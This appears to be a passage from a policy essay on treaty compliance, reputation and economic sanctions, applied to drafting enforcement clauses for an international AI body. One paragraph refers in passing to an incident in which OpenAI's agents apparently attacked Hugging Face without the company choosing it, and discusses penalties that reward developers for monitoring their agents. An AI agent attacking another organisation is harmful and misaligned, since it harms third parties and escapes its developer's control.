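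*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments may have a good record of compliance because they sign treaties that require little of them. It gives the analogy of a school board member who attends 15 concerts in each of two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals chose easier music.

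Downs and colleagues call a treaty *deep* if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. Under the model's assumptions, a suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent reduction. Even permanent suspension cannot protect a reduction of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the reductions get larger. To be deterred, a violator must expect to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from cheating, whatever the harm to the victim.

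The historical evidence is mixed. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments gave the World Trade Organization more automatic ways to authorise retaliation, which supports Downs and colleagues. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s also supports them. It was ambitious but had little enforcement, and they note that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced, which ambiguity in the treaty can hardly explain. However, agreements around the end of the Cold War removed whole classes of missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that this looks like deep cooperation but reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and the country might have disarmed anyway.

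An example in Chayes and Chayes supports their critics. A 1972 treaty allowed the Soviet Union to build certain radars only on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where their legality was arguable, and the United States did not react. It then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought that American silence over the first radars had encouraged the violation at Krasnoyarsk. If so, a prompt complaint about an unclear case would have been useful even without a sanction.

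Both accounts apply to AI, but to different duties. A developer gives up little by reporting incidents or admitting inspectors, so clear rules, technical help and modest penalties may be enough. A duty to stop a training run while rivals continue is far more demanding, since a developer or government that complies could lose billions. Good compliance with the first kind of duty is therefore probably very weak evidence of future compliance with the second.

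A penalty for negligence could have influenced OpenAI even though it did not choose to attack Hugging Face, because it did choose how closely to monitor its agents. Better monitoring reduces a developer's chance of having to pay, so a larger possible penalty should make it willing to spend more on monitoring. That incentive weakens if monitoring only produces evidence against the developer, so the body should substantially reduce penalties for incidents that a developer finds and reports itself.

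### How much a reputation is worth

A government that breaks its word may find it harder to make agreements later. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains how this could lead selfish states to comply. Other states expect a country with a good reputation to bear a greater burden to keep a promise than a country with a bad reputation would. The country with the good reputation can therefore obtain more in return for its promises.

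A reputation changes only when a state does something unexpected. Guzman points out that Iceland would gain no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. A state also loses little by breaking a promise that nobody expected it to keep. Others learn how reliable a state is when its promise is hard enough to keep that a less reliable state would break it, but a more reliable one would not.

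Reputation helps least when the stakes are highest. If every government expects the United States and China to ignore a limit that threatens their lead in AI, neither will lose much trust by doing so. Countries can also have separate reputations in different fields, so a reliable trading partner may be an unreliable party to an environmental treaty. Guzman still thinks reputation matters, and says it acts "at the margin" like every other influence on a government.

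An AI body can make reputation matter more by stating duties clearly, since other states learn little about a member from conduct that may or may not have been a breach. It can also start with small promises that members can keep and check. A government that has kept its promises for several years has a reputation to lose when the body asks it to promise something harder.

### How often economic sanctions work

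The most widely used figures on how often sanctions succeed come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007) by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. It covers sanctions between the First World War and 2000. The researchers gave each case a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By that standard, 34 per cent of 204 attempts succeeded.

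The success rate was 51 per cent when the sanctioning country wanted a modest change of policy and 21 per cent when it wanted to stop a military adventure. This difference fits the argument about deep treaties. A government under sanctions might well admit inspectors, but it is less likely to abandon a programme it regards as vital to its security.

The political scientist Robert Pape argued that even the average success rate was too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that the study's previous edition had counted as successes. He accepted only 5, less than 5 per cent of the 115. Of the other 35, he found that military force had decided the outcome in 18, the target had not made the concession in 8, 6 were trade disputes, and 3 were unclear. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied that Pape's test was too strict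 because governments normally combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure.

Pape is persuasive about the cases that force decided. But he left out trade disputes because he was studying attempts to change a country's political conduct. Trade disputes may be among the most relevant cases for an AI body, since it would often ask a company to change how it does business in return for market access.

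All these figures also leave out the threats that worked best, which are those that never had to be carried out. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break a rule. Sixty decide against it because they fear sanctions, and 20 more give way after a formal warning. The last 20 refuse and are sanctioned, and 7 of them eventually give in. A researcher who studied only the sanctions that took effect would report a success rate of 35 per cent, although the threat or the sanctions had worked on 87 of the 100 governments. The sanctioned governments are the hardest to influence, because they already knew about the penalty and refused to change course.

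In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found that many disputes involving the United States ended before it imposed any sanctions, and that those settlements tended to bring larger concessions than ones reached after sanctions were imposed. Researchers can count explicit threats, but where nobody has made one, they cannot easily tell whether a government obeys because it fears sanctions or was never going to break the rule. Defenders of any sanction can always claim that it prevented violations, so a record without violations is weak evidence on its own that the sanction works.

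For similar reasons, drafters should be careful with a finding that Scholefield and colleagues cite. Hoffman and others found that treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included ways to enforce them. Enforcement may have caused the better results, but governments may also accept it more readily in fields where they already expect to comply.

### Tests for a draft clause

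A drafter can put the following questions to any clause that threatens a sanction.

| Question | Sign of a weak clause |
|---|---|
| Would the expected cost exceed the gain, even with cautious estimates of *p* and *q*? | The fine is smaller than the gain, so it would fail even if it were certain |
| Would an honest developer or state still join? | The penalty is huge and the investigators often make mistakes |
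| Does the penalty survive withdrawal? | A party can leave before anyone applies it, as Canada did |
| Would those who must act still want to on the day? | Members would lose products that they cannot replace |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The clause says that members "may" respond, and silence ends the matter |
| When does the sanction begin? | It depends on a future negotiation, as under Kyoto |
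| Does compliance bring relief? | The party suffers as much after correcting the breach as before |
| Could a willing party fail through lack of skill or money? | The clause offers no help before the penalty |

A clause might read, "In the event of a serious breach, the Council may adopt appropriate measures." Diplomats like such wording because everyone can sign it. A developer could not estimate *S* from this clause, would assume a low *q*, and could expect its home state to spend months disputing which measures were appropriate.

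A stronger version would use a suspended sanction that members had already approved by the required majority: "The exclusion takes effect 30 days after investigators report that the developer has missed its deadline, unless members vote to keep it suspended. It applies to the whole corporate group for 90 days, and continues after that until investigators confirm that the breach is over. Withdrawal by the developer or its home state does not end it."

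The fixed 90 days are meant to deter the breach, and the open-ended part gives the developer a reason to correct it. A developer that corrected the breach on the tenth day would still be excluded for the other 80, so it would have little reason to hurry at the start. Drafters could let members shorten the fixed period for prompt correction, but each day removed would reduce the expected cost of the breach. In the example with a $2 billion gain and the higher odds, an exclusion shorter than about 64 days would not deter the breach.

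A clause that threatens to exclude a developer is credible only if it is clear who would enforce it. Before adopting the clause, each government could name the agency that would apply the exclusion, list the public services that use the developer's models, and identify a replacement for each model. If a government cannot replace the models its hospitals and tax offices use, the developer probably knows this and may doubt the threat.
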